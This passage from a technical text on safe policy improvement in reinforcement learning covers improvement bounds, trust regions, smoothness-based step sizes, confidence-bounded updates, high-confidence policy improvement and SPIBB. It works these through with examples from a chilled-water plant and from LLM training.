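$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ge\frac{a\,\bar{A}^+}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,a^2$$

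where $\bar{A}^+$ is the average advantage of $\pi^+$ over the old policy's situations.

The gain grows with $a$ but the possible loss grows with $a^2$, so a small enough $a$ always improves the policy. The loss grows with the square because unforeseen harm takes two departures from the old policy, one to reach an unfamiliar situation and another to act badly there. A single departure can't cause unforeseen harm, because the advantage already counts everything that follows from one new action if the old policy makes all later decisions.

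### A worked example

Let the largest advantage be 1 and the average advantage of the better policy be 0.1, with rewards between 0 and 1.

| | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed gain | a − 180a² | 10a − 19,800a² |
| Best mixing weight | 0.0028 | 0.00025 |
| Gain secured at that weight | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |
| Weight above which nothing is guaranteed | 0.0056 | 0.00051 |
| Scale of the return | 10 | 100 |

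With a discount of 0.9, the mixture follows the better policy in one decision out of 360. The cooling plant makes 288 decisions a day, so it would follow the better policy less than once a day on average. With a discount of 0.99, it would do so once every two weeks.

The best weight is $(1-\gamma)\bar{A}^+/(4\gamma A_{\max})$, and it secures a gain of $(\bar{A}^+)^2/(8\gamma A_{\max})$. The secured gain therefore hardly changes between the two columns, while the scale of the return grows tenfold. Relative to that scale, the gain from each update is about eleven times smaller with the longer horizon. The gain also depends on the square of the average advantage, so an average advantage of 0.05 secures only a quarter as much as 0.1. Updates therefore secure less as the policy improves and better actions become harder to find.

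The simplification in the fourth step of the proof weakens the guarantee only slightly here. The full formula gives a best weight of 0.0029 and still guarantees an improvement of 0.0014. For a complete switch to $\pi^+$, it allows a loss of 17, which is impossible on a scale of 10, so the bound is uninformative for large steps. Kakade and Langford note that their bound is exact for a certain two-situation system, but in most systems the result is better than the bound guarantees.

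Their method has two practical drawbacks. The first is that it assumes the learner can restart episodes from situations of its choice, and the guaranteed improvement is in the return from those starting points. In general, the same update isn't guaranteed to raise the return from the usual starting points. A live plant can't be restarted at will, so the guarantee has to use its natural starting points, and situations the plant seldom reaches then count for little. The second drawback is that the policy in service becomes a mixture of every policy the method has found, which after 100 updates means storing 101 networks. A single network could be trained to imitate the mixture, but the proof doesn't cover changes caused by errors in the imitation. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that neither this method nor the extension by Metelli and colleagues has a version for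 approximators such as neural networks that keeps the guarantee at every step.

### A bound for any two policies

Schulman and colleagues removed the restriction to mixtures. Their bound replaces the mixing weight with the largest total variation distance in any situation, and the constant 2 with 4. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam and colleagues replaced the largest distance with the average one:

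$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ge\Delta_\mu(\pi)-\frac{2\gamma\,\bar{A}_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar{D}_{\text{TV}}$$

$\bar{A}_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average advantage in any situation. The result follows from the two facts above. The predicted gain is wrong only because it uses how often the old policy visits each situation instead of how often the new one does, and the total variation distance limits how much these frequencies can differ.

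The penalty here contains the distance rather than its square, but it also contains $\bar{A}_{\max}$, which shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one. In the worked example, a mixture with weight $a$ has an $\bar{A}_{\max}$ of $a$ and a distance of at most $a$, so the guaranteed gain is again $a-180a^2$. The bound of Schulman and colleagues gives $a-360a^2$, which halves both the best weight and the guaranteed gain at that weight.

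Metelli and colleagues tightened the bound further by replacing the largest advantage with half the difference between the highest and lowest advantages. If the better policy's advantages ran from −0.2 to 1, half the difference would be 0.6, and the guaranteed gain would rise from 0.0014 to 0.0023.

These bounds suggest choosing the new policy that maximises the right-hand side. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) explains why this can never lower the return. At the old policy the distance is zero, so the right-hand side is also zero. Its maximum is therefore at least zero, and the true gain is at least as large as that maximum. The optimiser does not have to find the maximum, because any policy with a positive right-hand side is guaranteed to improve the return.

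Schulman and colleagues proved this for a version with KL divergence, but they found that the steps it allowed would be very small. Their practical algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), therefore maximises the predicted gain within a fixed limit δ on the average KL divergence. This limit defines a *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the old one for its data to predict their performance. In their experiments TRPO tended to improve steadily, but it had lost the proof. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) works out what remains. The old policy itself lies inside the trust region with a predicted gain of zero, so the chosen policy's predicted gain is at least zero. The true return can therefore fall by no more than the penalty, which is at most

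$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\bar{A}_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For a given $\bar{A}_{\max}$, halving the permitted loss means dividing the KL limit by four. Keeping the total variation distance within the worked example's 0.0028 by limiting the KL divergence would require a limit of about 0.000015. That is over 3,000 times smaller than the limit of 0.05 that worked well in the language-model runs described earlier.

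The same theory still supports current methods for language models. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the bound of Schulman and colleagues. Qi and colleagues adapted it to responses of at most $T$ tokens with no discount, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ would be infinite. Their penalty is

$$2R_{\max}\,T(T-1)\,\left(D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}\right)^2$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward that a response can earn, ignoring its sign. A response of $T$ tokens behaves exactly like a discounted task with an effective horizon of $T$: for rewards of at most 1, ten tokens give a factor of 180 and a hundred give 19,800, the same as in the table above.

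They also derive a second penalty, $4R_{\max}$ times the total variation distance added up over the response, which is smaller when responses are long. This penalty can never guarantee an improvement, because it always exceeds the predicted gain, which is at most $2R_{\max}$ times the same total. It can only bound how much worse an update might make the policy.

### The smoothness bound

The bounds so far limit the change in behaviour, but the step size controls the change in parameters. Papini and colleagues give a guarantee in terms of the parameters directly. It rests on smoothness, which means that the slope of the return cannot change too abruptly. If moving the parameters by a distance $x$ never changes the gradient by more than $Lx$, then

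$$J(\theta_{\text{new}})-J(\theta)\ge\langle\Delta\theta,\nabla J(\theta)\rangle-\frac{L}{2}\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which here is the gain that the current gradient predicts for the step Δθ. For a gradient step with step size α, the right-hand side becomes $\left(\alpha-\frac{L}{2}\alpha^2\right)\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$. This lower bound is largest at α = 1/L, where the gain is at least $\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2/(2L)$, and it falls to zero at α = 2/L.

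In the earlier example of chilled water at 6 °C, each degree warmer saved 30 kilowatt-hours a day. Suppose this slope can change by at most 40 for each degree, so $L$ is 40. The best step size is 1/40 = 0.025, which moves the water to 6.75 °C and saves at least 11 kilowatt-hours a day. A step size of 0.01 saves at least 7. A step size of 0.1 would move the water to 9 °C and could increase daily use by as much as 90 kilowatt-hours. The best step is the longest one over which the slope cannot change sign, because a slope of 30 that falls by 40 per degree reaches zero after 0.75 °C.

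Measuring the temperature in Fahrenheit changes both the slope and $L$, but the recommended move is still 0.75 °C. So with one parameter, the bound avoids the dependence on units that makes raw parameter distance a poor measure. But a network with millions of parameters has a single $L$, set by the direction in which the return curves most sharply, so one sensitive direction slows progress in every other.

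Papini and colleagues calculate a value of $L$ that is always large enough for common kinds of policy:

$$L=\frac{(\kappa+\xi)\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{2\gamma R\,\psi^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

$R$ is the largest absolute reward, and ψ, κ and ξ limit how sharply the action probabilities respond to the parameters. If $R$ and all three constants are 1, then $L$ is 2,000 at a discount of 0.9 and 2,000,000 at 0.99. A horizon ten times as long makes the safe step size a thousand times smaller. The distance the parameters move may shrink by less than that, because the gradient can be larger over a longer horizon.

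### What the guarantees assume

All these bounds contain the largest reward or advantage. If there is no largest one, the safe step is zero. In the load balancer described earlier, a queue can grow without limit, so a reward equal to minus the queue length has no bound. Capping the penalty at 10,000 requests would restore the guarantee, but the reward would then be the same for a queue of 10,000 as for one of a million.

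The guarantee also requires the environment to stay the same, because the identity compares two policies on one system, with the same rewards and the same consequences for each action. Suppose mineral scale in the chillers lowers every policy's return by 0.01 while the engineers prepare an update. The guaranteed gain in the worked example is only 0.0014, so the new policy may well score lower than the old one did before the scale built up. It might still beat the old policy under the new conditions, but the guarantee applies only if the advantages have not changed. If they have, a smaller step does not correct the outdated measurements.

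Discounting is easier to overlook. At the cooling plant, a discount of 0.9 gives little weight to anything more than a couple of hours away, so an update can meet the guarantee even if it saves energy this afternoon but wastes more tonight. *ACPO* (2023) derives a bound for the undiscounted average reward over an unlimited time. The bound requires the system to be ergodic, which roughly means that it can always get from any situation to any other. A policy that can permanently damage a chiller breaks this condition.

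Finally, the reward has to include the harm, because small steps only limit how fast harm outside the reward can grow. If such a harm scores between 0 and 1 at each decision and the average total variation distance is $\bar{D}_{\text{TV}}$, the harm's discounted total can rise by at most $\bar{D}_{\text{TV}}/(1-\gamma)^2$. In the worked example at a discount of 0.9, this limit is 0.28 on a scale of 10, about 200 times the gain that the update secures.

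### Danger measured separately from the reward

If the danger is measured separately, as a cost, the same mathematics can limit it directly. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) explains that the total variation bound works in both directions and for any recorded quantity, so it also limits how much a cost can rise. Achiam and colleagues used this to build CPO, an algorithm that maximises the predicted gain while keeping a predicted cost within a limit. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024), CPO's updates improve the return but satisfy the limit only approximately, because the predicted cost, like the predicted gain, is calculated over the situations the old policy encountered.

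*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) goes further and guarantees that a single step raises the return and lowers the risk. It gives each situation a danger score, which is 0 if the situation breaches no limit and approaches 1 as the breaches get worse. A policy's risk from a given starting situation is the discounted sum of these scores, with later scores counting for less after a breach. This risk lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 only if the policy never breaches a limit. The step lowers the average of this risk over all starting situations.

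Each update then has two gradients to work with: $g_{\text{task}}$, the direction that raises the return fastest, and $g_{\text{risk}}$, the direction that lowers the risk fastest. If the angle between them is at most 90 degrees, moving a little along both improves both. If it is wider, they conflict, and the method removes from each gradient the part that works against the other:

$$g_{\text{task}}^{+}=g_{\text{task}}-\langle g_{\text{task}},u\rangle\,u,\qquad u=\frac{g_{\text{risk}}}{\|g_{\text{risk}}\|}$$

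Here $u$ is the risk gradient scaled to length 1. The formula for $g_{\text{risk}}^{+}$ is the same with the two gradients exchanged. The update $g$ is a weighted sum of the two corrected directions, with weights that give both terms the same length. Every weighted sum of these directions with positive weights lies in a region called the safety cone.

For example, take a policy with two parameters, where $g_{\text{task}}$ is (10, 0) and $g_{\text{risk}}$ is (−0.6, 0.8). Moving along their sum, (9.4, 0.8), raises both the return and the risk, because the task gradient is much longer. The corrected directions are (6.4, 4.8) and (0, 0.8). Their weighted sum is about (0.58, 1.16), which has a positive inner product with both original gradients.

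The step size comes from applying the smoothness bound twice. If $L_{\text{task}}$ and $L_{\text{risk}}$ are the smoothness constants of the return and the risk, a step of size η along $g$ raises the return by at least

$$\eta\left(\langle g,g_{\text{task}}\rangle-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\,L_{\text{task}}\|g\|^2\right)$$

and lowers the risk by at least the matching expression. The choice of weights ensures that $\|g\|^2$ is at most four times either inner product. Both expressions are therefore positive whenever η is below $1/(2L_{\text{task}})$ and $1/(2L_{\text{risk}})$. This limit does not depend on how strongly the gradients conflict or on which is longer.

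The size of the improvement depends on how much the gradients conflict, because both inner products shrink with the squared sine of the angle between them. At 170 degrees, the squared sine is 0.03. When the gradients point in almost opposite directions, the algorithm follows only the risk gradient and no longer guarantees that the return will improve. If they are exactly opposed, no direction can improve both risk and return.

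The proof assumes exact gradients for both quantities, known smoothness constants, and a system in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A building full of people does not meet the last assumption. Breaches can also still occur when average risk falls, and the policy may become more dangerous from one starting situation if it becomes safer from others.

Hao and colleagues tested the method, CCPO, on simulated robots that had to reach goals without breaching safety limits. The table shows the share of episodes with a breach and the return, both averaged over the last tenth of training.

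| Task | CCPO, breaches | CCPO, return | CPO, breaches | CPO, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 4.9% | 23.7 | 50.2% | 22.4 |
| CarGoal | 0.5% | 28.6 | 46.9% | 12.7 |
| DoggoGoal | 0.3% | 25.1 | 4.8% | 25.7 |
| RacecarGoal | 4.5% | 13.9 | 26.1% | 17.7 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to CPO, which tries to keep an average cost within a budget, not to avoid every breach. In a simpler simulation of emergency braking, both methods stopped in time from all 15 starting points, but CCPO's average cost was 1% above the optimum and CPO's was 39% above. These runs used sampled gradients, a learned estimate of the risk and PPO-style clipping, so they are evidence that the projection is useful but do not test the guarantee.

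## Estimating a safe step from live data

The engineer in the chilled-water example knew that each degree warmer saves 30 kilowatt-hours a day. On a real plant, that number is estimated from a batch of recorded days, and another batch would give a different estimate. If the true slope is −5, so that each degree warmer uses 5 kilowatt-hours more a day, every step towards warmer water raises energy use, and a smaller step only limits the increase.

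### A confidence bound on the gradient

Statistical methods can often bound the error in an estimated gradient, even though the error itself is unknown. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient estimated from $N$ episodes. A confidence bound is a number $e$ such that the true gradient lies within a distance $e$ of $\hat g$ with probability at least $1-p$, where $p$ is the risk of failure the engineer accepts. For the simplest bounds, $e=d/\sqrt N$, where $d$ depends on $p$ and on how much single-episode estimates vary.

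In *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, the source of the smoothness bound for exact gradients, Papini and colleagues adapt that bound to estimates. At worst, the error points straight against the step. The gain that the true gradient predicts for a step of $\alpha\hat g$ is then $\alpha\|\hat g\|(\|\hat g\|-e)$, so with probability at least $1-p$

$$J(\theta_{\text{new}})-J(\theta)\ge\alpha\|\hat g\|\left(\|\hat g\|-e\right)-\frac{L}{2}\alpha^2\|\hat g\|^2$$

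The right-hand side is largest at

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{L}\left(1-\frac{e}{\|\hat g\|}\right)$$

where it guarantees a gain of $(\|\hat g\|-e)^2/(2L)$. With no error this is the exact result again. As the error grows, the step shrinks, and it reaches zero when $e$ equals the length of the estimated gradient. At that point the data are compatible with a true gradient of zero, and beyond it with one that points the other way. The only safe course is to keep the old policy and collect more episodes.

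In the example, $L$ was 40. If the estimated slope is 30 with an error of at most 15, the best step size falls from 0.025 to 0.0125. The water warms by 0.375 °C instead of 0.75 °C, and the guaranteed saving falls from 11 kilowatt-hours a day to 2.8.

### How many episodes to collect

A larger batch reduces the estimation error and so permits a longer step, but users of a live system stay on the old policy until the batch is full. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2017), in *Adaptive Batch Size for Safe Policy Gradients*, therefore maximised the guaranteed gain divided by the number of episodes. Maximising the gain alone would make the best batch infinitely large.

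They worked with Gaussian policies, which compute a setting and add normally distributed noise to it. Their bound is most favourable when the update changes only the parameter with the steepest estimated slope. Let $g$ be the size of that slope and $c$ a constant that plays the same role as $L/2$.

1. The true slope is at least $g-e$ and at most $g+e$. The guaranteed gain uses the pessimistic value each time, which gives $\alpha(g-e)^2-c\,\alpha^2(g+e)^2$.
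2. For a given batch, the best step size is $\frac{(g-e)^2}{2c(g+e)^2}$, and it guarantees a gain of $\frac{(g-e)^4}{4c(g+e)^2}$.
3. Dividing by $N=d^2/e^2$ leaves, apart from constants, a function of $x=e/g$ alone: $x^2(1-x)^4/(1+x)^2$.
4. This function peaks where $2x^2+3x-1=0$, at $x\approx0.28$. The best batch is therefore the one that brings the error down to 28% of the estimated slope.

Because the best $x$ is the same for every slope, the best step size never changes. The batch size does all the adapting:

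$$\alpha=\frac{0.158}{c},\qquad N=\frac{12.7\,d^2}{g^2}$$

The guaranteed gain is about $0.041\,g^2/c$, or 16% of what an exactly known gradient would secure. (The theorem as printed gives $0.16\,g^2$, which leaves out a factor of $1/(4c)$. The figure here comes from putting the chosen step and batch into the paper's own general formula.)

The later paper repeats the calculation with the less pessimistic bound above. The best step size is then $1/(2L)$, and the best batch size is $4d^2/\|\hat g\|^2$. Compared with exact gradients, the step size is half as large and the guaranteed gain is a quarter as large.

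Suppose single-day estimates of the chilled-water slope have a standard deviation of 60. Chebyshev's inequality, which assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, gives $d=60/\sqrt p$. At 95% confidence and an estimated slope of 30, the best batch is 320 days. When the water is close to its best temperature and the slope has fallen to 10, the best batch is 2,880 days, nearly eight years, for a guaranteed saving of 0.3 kilowatt-hours a day. Halving the slope cuts the guaranteed gain to a quarter and makes the best batch four times as long, so the gain per episode falls to a sixteenth.

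The right batch size also depends on the slope that the batch is meant to estimate. Papini and colleagues suggest recalculating the batch size after every episode and updating the policy as soon as there are enough episodes. Strictly, this weakens the guarantee, because the confidence bound applies to a batch size fixed in advance. Anyone who checks repeatedly is more likely to stop when chance has inflated the estimated slope.

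### Small steps in the wrong direction

The 2017 paper tested fixed step and batch sizes on a simple control problem. Each action shifts a position, and the reward penalises both the distance from zero and the size of the action. The policy multiplies the position by its single parameter and adds noise to get the action. The paper gives the parameter's best value as −0.59. Each run started nearby, at −0.55, and used a million episodes, enough for about 100 updates with batches of 10,000 or about 10,000 updates with batches of 100. The table shows the percentage of updates that did not lower the expected return.

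| Step size | Noise 0.5, batch 10,000 | Noise 0.5, batch 1,000 | Noise 0.5, batch 100 | Noise 1, batch 10,000 | Noise 1, batch 1,000 | Noise 1, batch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95.96 | 52.85 | 49.79 | 24.24 | 37.4 | 50.4 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 73.27 | 51.41 | 100 | 27.03 | 46.08 |
| 0.00001 | 98.99 | 81.88 | 55.69 | 100 | 99.9 | 39.04 |
| 0.000001 | 100 | 83.88 | 58.44 | 100 | 100 | 86.04 |

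With noise of 0.5, a step size of 0.001 and batches of 100, an update was as likely to hurt as to help. Making the steps a thousand times smaller raised the share of harmless updates only from 50% to 58%, while making the batches a hundred times larger raised it to 96%. The smaller steps presumably did less harm each time, but the table doesn't show the size of the losses, only how often they occurred.

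With noise of 1 and a step size of 0.001, the largest batch surprisingly did worst, with 24% of updates harmless against 50% for the smallest. Papini and colleagues don't explain this. The step size multiplied by the number of updates is a rough measure of how far a run can travel. In each of the three columns for noise of 1, the share of harmless updates is lowest where this product is 0.1. Where it is 0.01, nearly all updates were harmless. It looks as if accurate steps first improve the policy and then carry it past the point where measured performance peaks, after which every further step counts as a loss. Noisy steps go in both directions, so about half of them count as gains.

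A mismatch between two versions of the problem is a more plausible cause than overlong steps, since a single step would have to be over 30 times longer to jump past the peak. The simulation keeps positions and actions between −2 and 2, but the stated best return of −13.21 comes from the standard formula without those limits. In later runs the simulated policies beat that figure, with average returns as high as −9.66. If the formula scored the updates while the simulation supplied the gradients, accurate steps would move toward the simulation's optimum and pass the formula's optimum on the way. With noise of 0.5 the policy seldom reaches the limits, which would explain why large batches behaved normally at that level.

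If this is right, the odd result is a warning that a larger batch reduces random error but makes the policy follow any systematic error more closely, such as the error from a badly calibrated energy meter.

### Which confidence bound to use

The same paper then tested an adaptive batch size over 30 million episodes, with a starting parameter of 0 and noise of 1. It compared three bounds. Chebyshev's inequality uses the variance of the single-episode estimates. Hoeffding's uses their range, the gap between the largest and smallest possible values. The empirical Bernstein bound combines the variance observed in the data with a range term that shrinks quickly as the batch grows. The returns in the table are averages over all episodes, so slow learning lowers them.

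| Bound | Accepted risk *p* | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | 0.05 | −11.84 |
| Chebyshev | 0.95 | −10.61 |
| Hoeffding, theoretical range | 0.95 | −11.91 |
| Bernstein, theoretical range | 0.95 | −10.22 |
| Hoeffding, observed range | 0.95 | −9.86 |
| Bernstein, observed range | 0.95 | −9.66 |

Hoeffding's bound did badly with the theoretical range because that range covers combinations of position, action and reward that never occur together. With the range observed so far, it did almost as well as Bernstein's bound, but the proof is then no longer rigorous, because the next episode may fall outside the observed range.

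None of the updates in the Chebyshev runs lowered the return, even with an accepted risk of 0.95, because both Chebyshev's bound and the batch rule are conservative. At $p=0.95$, Chebyshev's error is about one standard error, and the batch rule requires the estimated slope to be 3.56 times that error. If the errors are roughly normal, the chance that the true slope points the other way is about 1 in 8,000. At $p=0.05$, the estimated slope has to be 16 standard errors from zero, which takes 19 times as many episodes. The accepted risk is therefore a poor guide to the real risk, and Papini and colleagues recommend setting the accepted risk high in practice.

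That advice comes from a problem with one parameter. With $m$ parameters, every slope needs its own error bound, and the stated confidence is $(1-p)^m$. For 100 parameters and $p = 0.05$, the confidence is 0.6%.

### Testing the finished policy

An engineer can also test the updated policy directly, whatever the size of the step. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposes a method in which the engineer sets a minimum acceptable expected return and an accepted risk $p$. The probability that the method selects a policy below that minimum is at most $p$.

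1. Set aside four fifths of the recorded episodes for testing.
2. Use the remaining fifth to find one promising candidate policy.
3. From the test episodes, calculate a lower bound on the candidate's return that holds with probability $1-p$.
4. If the lower bound reaches the minimum, deploy the candidate. Otherwise report "No Solution Found" and keep the old policy.

The split matters because a search that tries many policies on the same data will find some that look good by luck. Testing just two policies on the same episodes can double the risk of accepting a bad one.

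For the third stage, Thomas and colleagues estimate the candidate's return from the old policy's episodes using *importance sampling*, which multiplies each episode's total reward by the probability ratios of all its actions. An episode that the candidate would produce twice as often as the old policy counts double. The estimate is right on average, but it can vary enormously. Suppose the old policy picks each of two settings half the time, and the candidate picks one of them 60% of the time. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and the average of their squares is 1.04. Over ten decisions, the average squared weight is 1.5. Over the 288 decisions that the cooling plant makes in a day, it is about 80,000, so a few days with huge weights would largely determine the estimate. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes this exponential growth of variance with task length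 as well known.

Where episodes are short enough, the method can make large updates. Thomas and colleagues tried it on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Given 5,000 episodes, it reached an optimal policy in one update. A first improvement took 900 episodes with a confidence bound that makes no false assumptions, and as few as 50 with bootstrapping, which resamples the data to estimate how far an average might be off and gives only approximate guarantees. In a small gridworld, a single policy change by conservative policy iteration would have required more episodes than the whole experiment contained.

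Limiting the size of the update becomes useful again when data are scarce, because the search then tends to find candidates that look excellent on the first fifth of the data but fail the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore mixed the candidate with the old policy and chose the mixing weight by cross-validation, which repeatedly hides part of the data and checks the choice against it. This cut the number of episodes needed from 900 to 400.

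Running the method repeatedly let better policies supply the later data. On Mountain Car, repeated updates over 200 episodes reached a return of 0.7 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for a single update from 200 episodes. The method wrongly accepted a policy in under 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never in the other two tasks, although the allowed risk was 5%.

That risk, $p$, applies to each update separately. The original paper claimed that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over $k$ updates was at most $2p$. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to $kp$. If $p$ is 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer guarantees anything.

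Thomas and colleagues kept the minimum at the first policy's return, so a later policy could be worse than the one it replaced. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) raises the minimum with each update. Its driving policy changes only if the bootstrap lower bound on the candidate's return exceeds the current policy's estimated return. This comes closer to monotonic improvement, but the rule doesn't account for error in the current policy's estimate. If chance has made the current policy look worse than it is, a slightly worse candidate can pass.

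### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, a method that decides separately for each action in each situation whether the new policy can depart from the old one, rather than accepting or rejecting the whole policy at once. SPIBB counts how often the records contain each pair of situation and action. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action. Among the actions that meet the threshold, it gives all the remaining probability to the one that looks best in a model built from the data.

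In the earlier example, the old policy set the water to 6, 7 or 8 °C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With 1,000 records of that situation and a threshold of 150, 8 °C has only about 100 records, so its probability stays at 0.1. If 7 °C looks better than 6 °C, the new policy gives it the remaining 0.9. The total variation distance between the old and new policies is then 0.7, far beyond the trust regions described earlier. In situations with few records, the policy doesn't change.

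Laroche and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 squares where a quarter of all moves go in the wrong direction. The old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible one 0.6. They generated 100,000 sets of data and measured the average score in the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning from the same data improved the average score but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large data sets. The old policy took some actions so rarely that the data held only one or two examples of them, and a lucky outcome made a poor action look excellent. SPIBB largely avoided this problem. A variant that may lower the probability of a rarely taken action but never raise it was safer still. Its average score in the worst 1% of runs stayed above the old policy's score, although the proof doesn't cover this variant.

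The proof is a different matter from the practice. To guarantee with probability $1-p$ that the new policy's return is at most ζ below the old one's, the threshold has to be

$$n=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{p}$$

where $S$ is the number of situations, $A$ the number of actions and $V_{\max}$ the largest possible return, ignoring its sign. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) works this out for a toy problem in which a boat drifts towards a waterfall, with 25 positions and five actions. The old policy's return is about 30, and the permitted loss is 8. At 95% confidence the formula demands about 2.07 million records of an action in a position before the policy may change there. (The paper prints 1,832,114, which matches a 95% risk of failure, not 5%.) At 300 records a day, the cooling plant would need almost 19 years to collect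 that many for one action in one situation, even if it did nothing else. The thresholds in the experiments of Laroche and colleagues were more like 10 or 20.

Part of this demand comes from the term $2^S$, which allows for any action leading to any situation. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by splitting each random outcome into a chain of two-way choices. The boat either lands in position 1 or doesn't; if it doesn't, it either lands in position 2 or doesn't, and so on. The splitting is used only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same, but the required count now grows with the logarithm of the number of situations instead of in proportion to it. Putting two outcomes and the longer list of situations created by the splitting into the formula above lowers the boat's threshold only to about 1.2 million. With 10,000 situations and five actions,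 the same change would lower the threshold by a factor of about 260.

Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the all-or-nothing threshold with a limit that tightens gradually as records get scarcer. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* found that the 2019 algorithms are not provably safe and presented a version that is. On the boat problem, where the old policy scored 29.5, the corrected version's worst 1% of runs averaged 29.7 after 10,000 recorded steps and 35.4 after a million. Its guaranteed minimum score was 21.5 throughout. This bound held in all 10,000 runs, but an operator relying on it alone would have to accept a possible loss of 8, even though the new policy improved on the old one.

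SPIBB and high-confidence improvement run short of data for different reasons. The amount of data SPIBB needs grows with the number of situations, but only polynomially with the effective horizon, so it can handle long tasks with few situations. The importance sampling used in high-confidence improvement doesn't require counting situations, so it suits short tasks with many of them. The cooling plant is hard for both methods because it has long days and 50 continuous sensor readings.

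Continuous readings almost never repeat exactly, so SPIBB needs a way to count similar situations together. Laroche and colleagues tried this on a simulated helicopter with a neural-network policy, giving each record more weight the closer it was to the situation in question. An ordinary network trained on 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps did worse on average than the old policy. SPIBB with a threshold of 8 or more beat the old policy both on average and in the worst 10% of runs. The proof covers only exact counts, and the helicopter's state is simple enough for distance to be a sensible measure of similarity. For fifty sensors in different units, or for a conversation, somebody would have to design or learn a measure of similarity, and a bad one would allow large changes in situations that the data don't really cover.

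## Why cautious steps slow learning, and more so in large systems

In the worked example with a discount of 0.9, the best guaranteed update followed the better policy in only one of every 360 decisions. Some of this caution protects users, but some is needed only because of loose bounds in the proof. A tighter proof can allow larger steps without adding risk, but it can't shorten the time needed to measure a small gain.

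### Constants that assume the worst

The smoothness bound contains a constant $L$, an upper limit on how abruptly the slope of the return can change. The formula for $L$ has to cover the worst case among all systems with rewards of a given size. In most real systems the slope changes much less abruptly than that, so $L$ is usually larger than it needs to be. The safe step size is inversely proportional to $L$, so an $L$ that is 100 times too large makes every step 100 times too small.

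In the 2022 journal version of their paper on smoothness, Papini and colleagues tested how much this matters. Their first task was a small control problem with ten decisions per episode and a one-parameter policy. For this task, the formula given earlier puts $L$ at about 1,350. A newer formula, which grows less steeply with the effective horizon, gives about 200, so a step size of $1/(2L)$ is 0.0025.

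The Safe Policy Gradient paper compared its algorithm with the adaptive-batch method from 2017, setting the total risk of failure at 5% for both. The task has an exact formula for the expected return, so random variation between episodes could not hide a loss. Both methods improved monotonically, but in most updates the new method's step size was more than 100 times larger. It learned faster, although it made fewer updates and usually waited for larger batches. On this task, the older method's steps were usually at least 100 times smaller than they needed to be for safety.

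Doubling the step size to $1/L$ also kept the improvement monotonic and reached a good policy sooner, but the original step size gave a higher return in the long run.

The second task was cart-pole, a standard problem in which a program keeps a pole upright by pushing the cart beneath it left or right. Papini and colleagues ran their algorithm with looser guarantees and compared it with an ordinary gradient method that had no guarantee and a fixed batch of 100 episodes. The looser the guarantee, the faster the policy learned. Even the ordinary method showed no marked oscillation, which they read as a sign that their settings were still too cautious. This is good evidence that the batches were larger than necessary. It is weaker evidence about the steps, because every run used the same step size, $1/L$, and none tested a longer one.

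Both policies in these tests were simple enough that $L$ could be calculated exactly. For a neural network, the calculation requires bounds on how sharply the output can respond to the weights in every possible situation. Papini and colleagues give only a preliminary analysis of such networks and leave the rest to future work.

### Long tasks and many parameters

Better constants help less when the task is long. In the bound that Qi and colleagues derived for language models, the penalty is $2R_{\max}T(T-1)$ times the square of the largest total variation distance. For a response of 1,000 tokens with rewards between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.0007 already gives a penalty of 0.98, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if the predicted gain is nearly the whole reward range. A response ten times as long needs a distance ten times smaller for the same penalty. The limit of 0.15 that worked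 in their training runs is over 200 times larger than 0.0007, and gives a penalty of about 45,000 for the 1,000-token response.

The other penalty, $4R_{\max}$ times the distance added up over the response, grows only in proportion to length. But if all 1,000 tokens change by 0.0007, it comes to 2.8, which is worse than the 0.98 from the penalty based on the largest distance. When all tokens change equally, it is the smaller of the two only above a distance of about 0.002, where both are around 8 and too large to rule anything out. It does better when the change is uneven. If only ten of the 1,000 tokens change by 0.0007, it falls to 0.028 while the other stays at 0.98, though even then it can only limit a loss.

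Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, looked for bounds that grow more slowly. The penalty depends on how far the text before each token may have drifted from what the old policy would have written. The classical bound assumes this drift can grow by a fixed amount at every token, so after enough tokens it exceeds 1, the maximum possible total variation distance.

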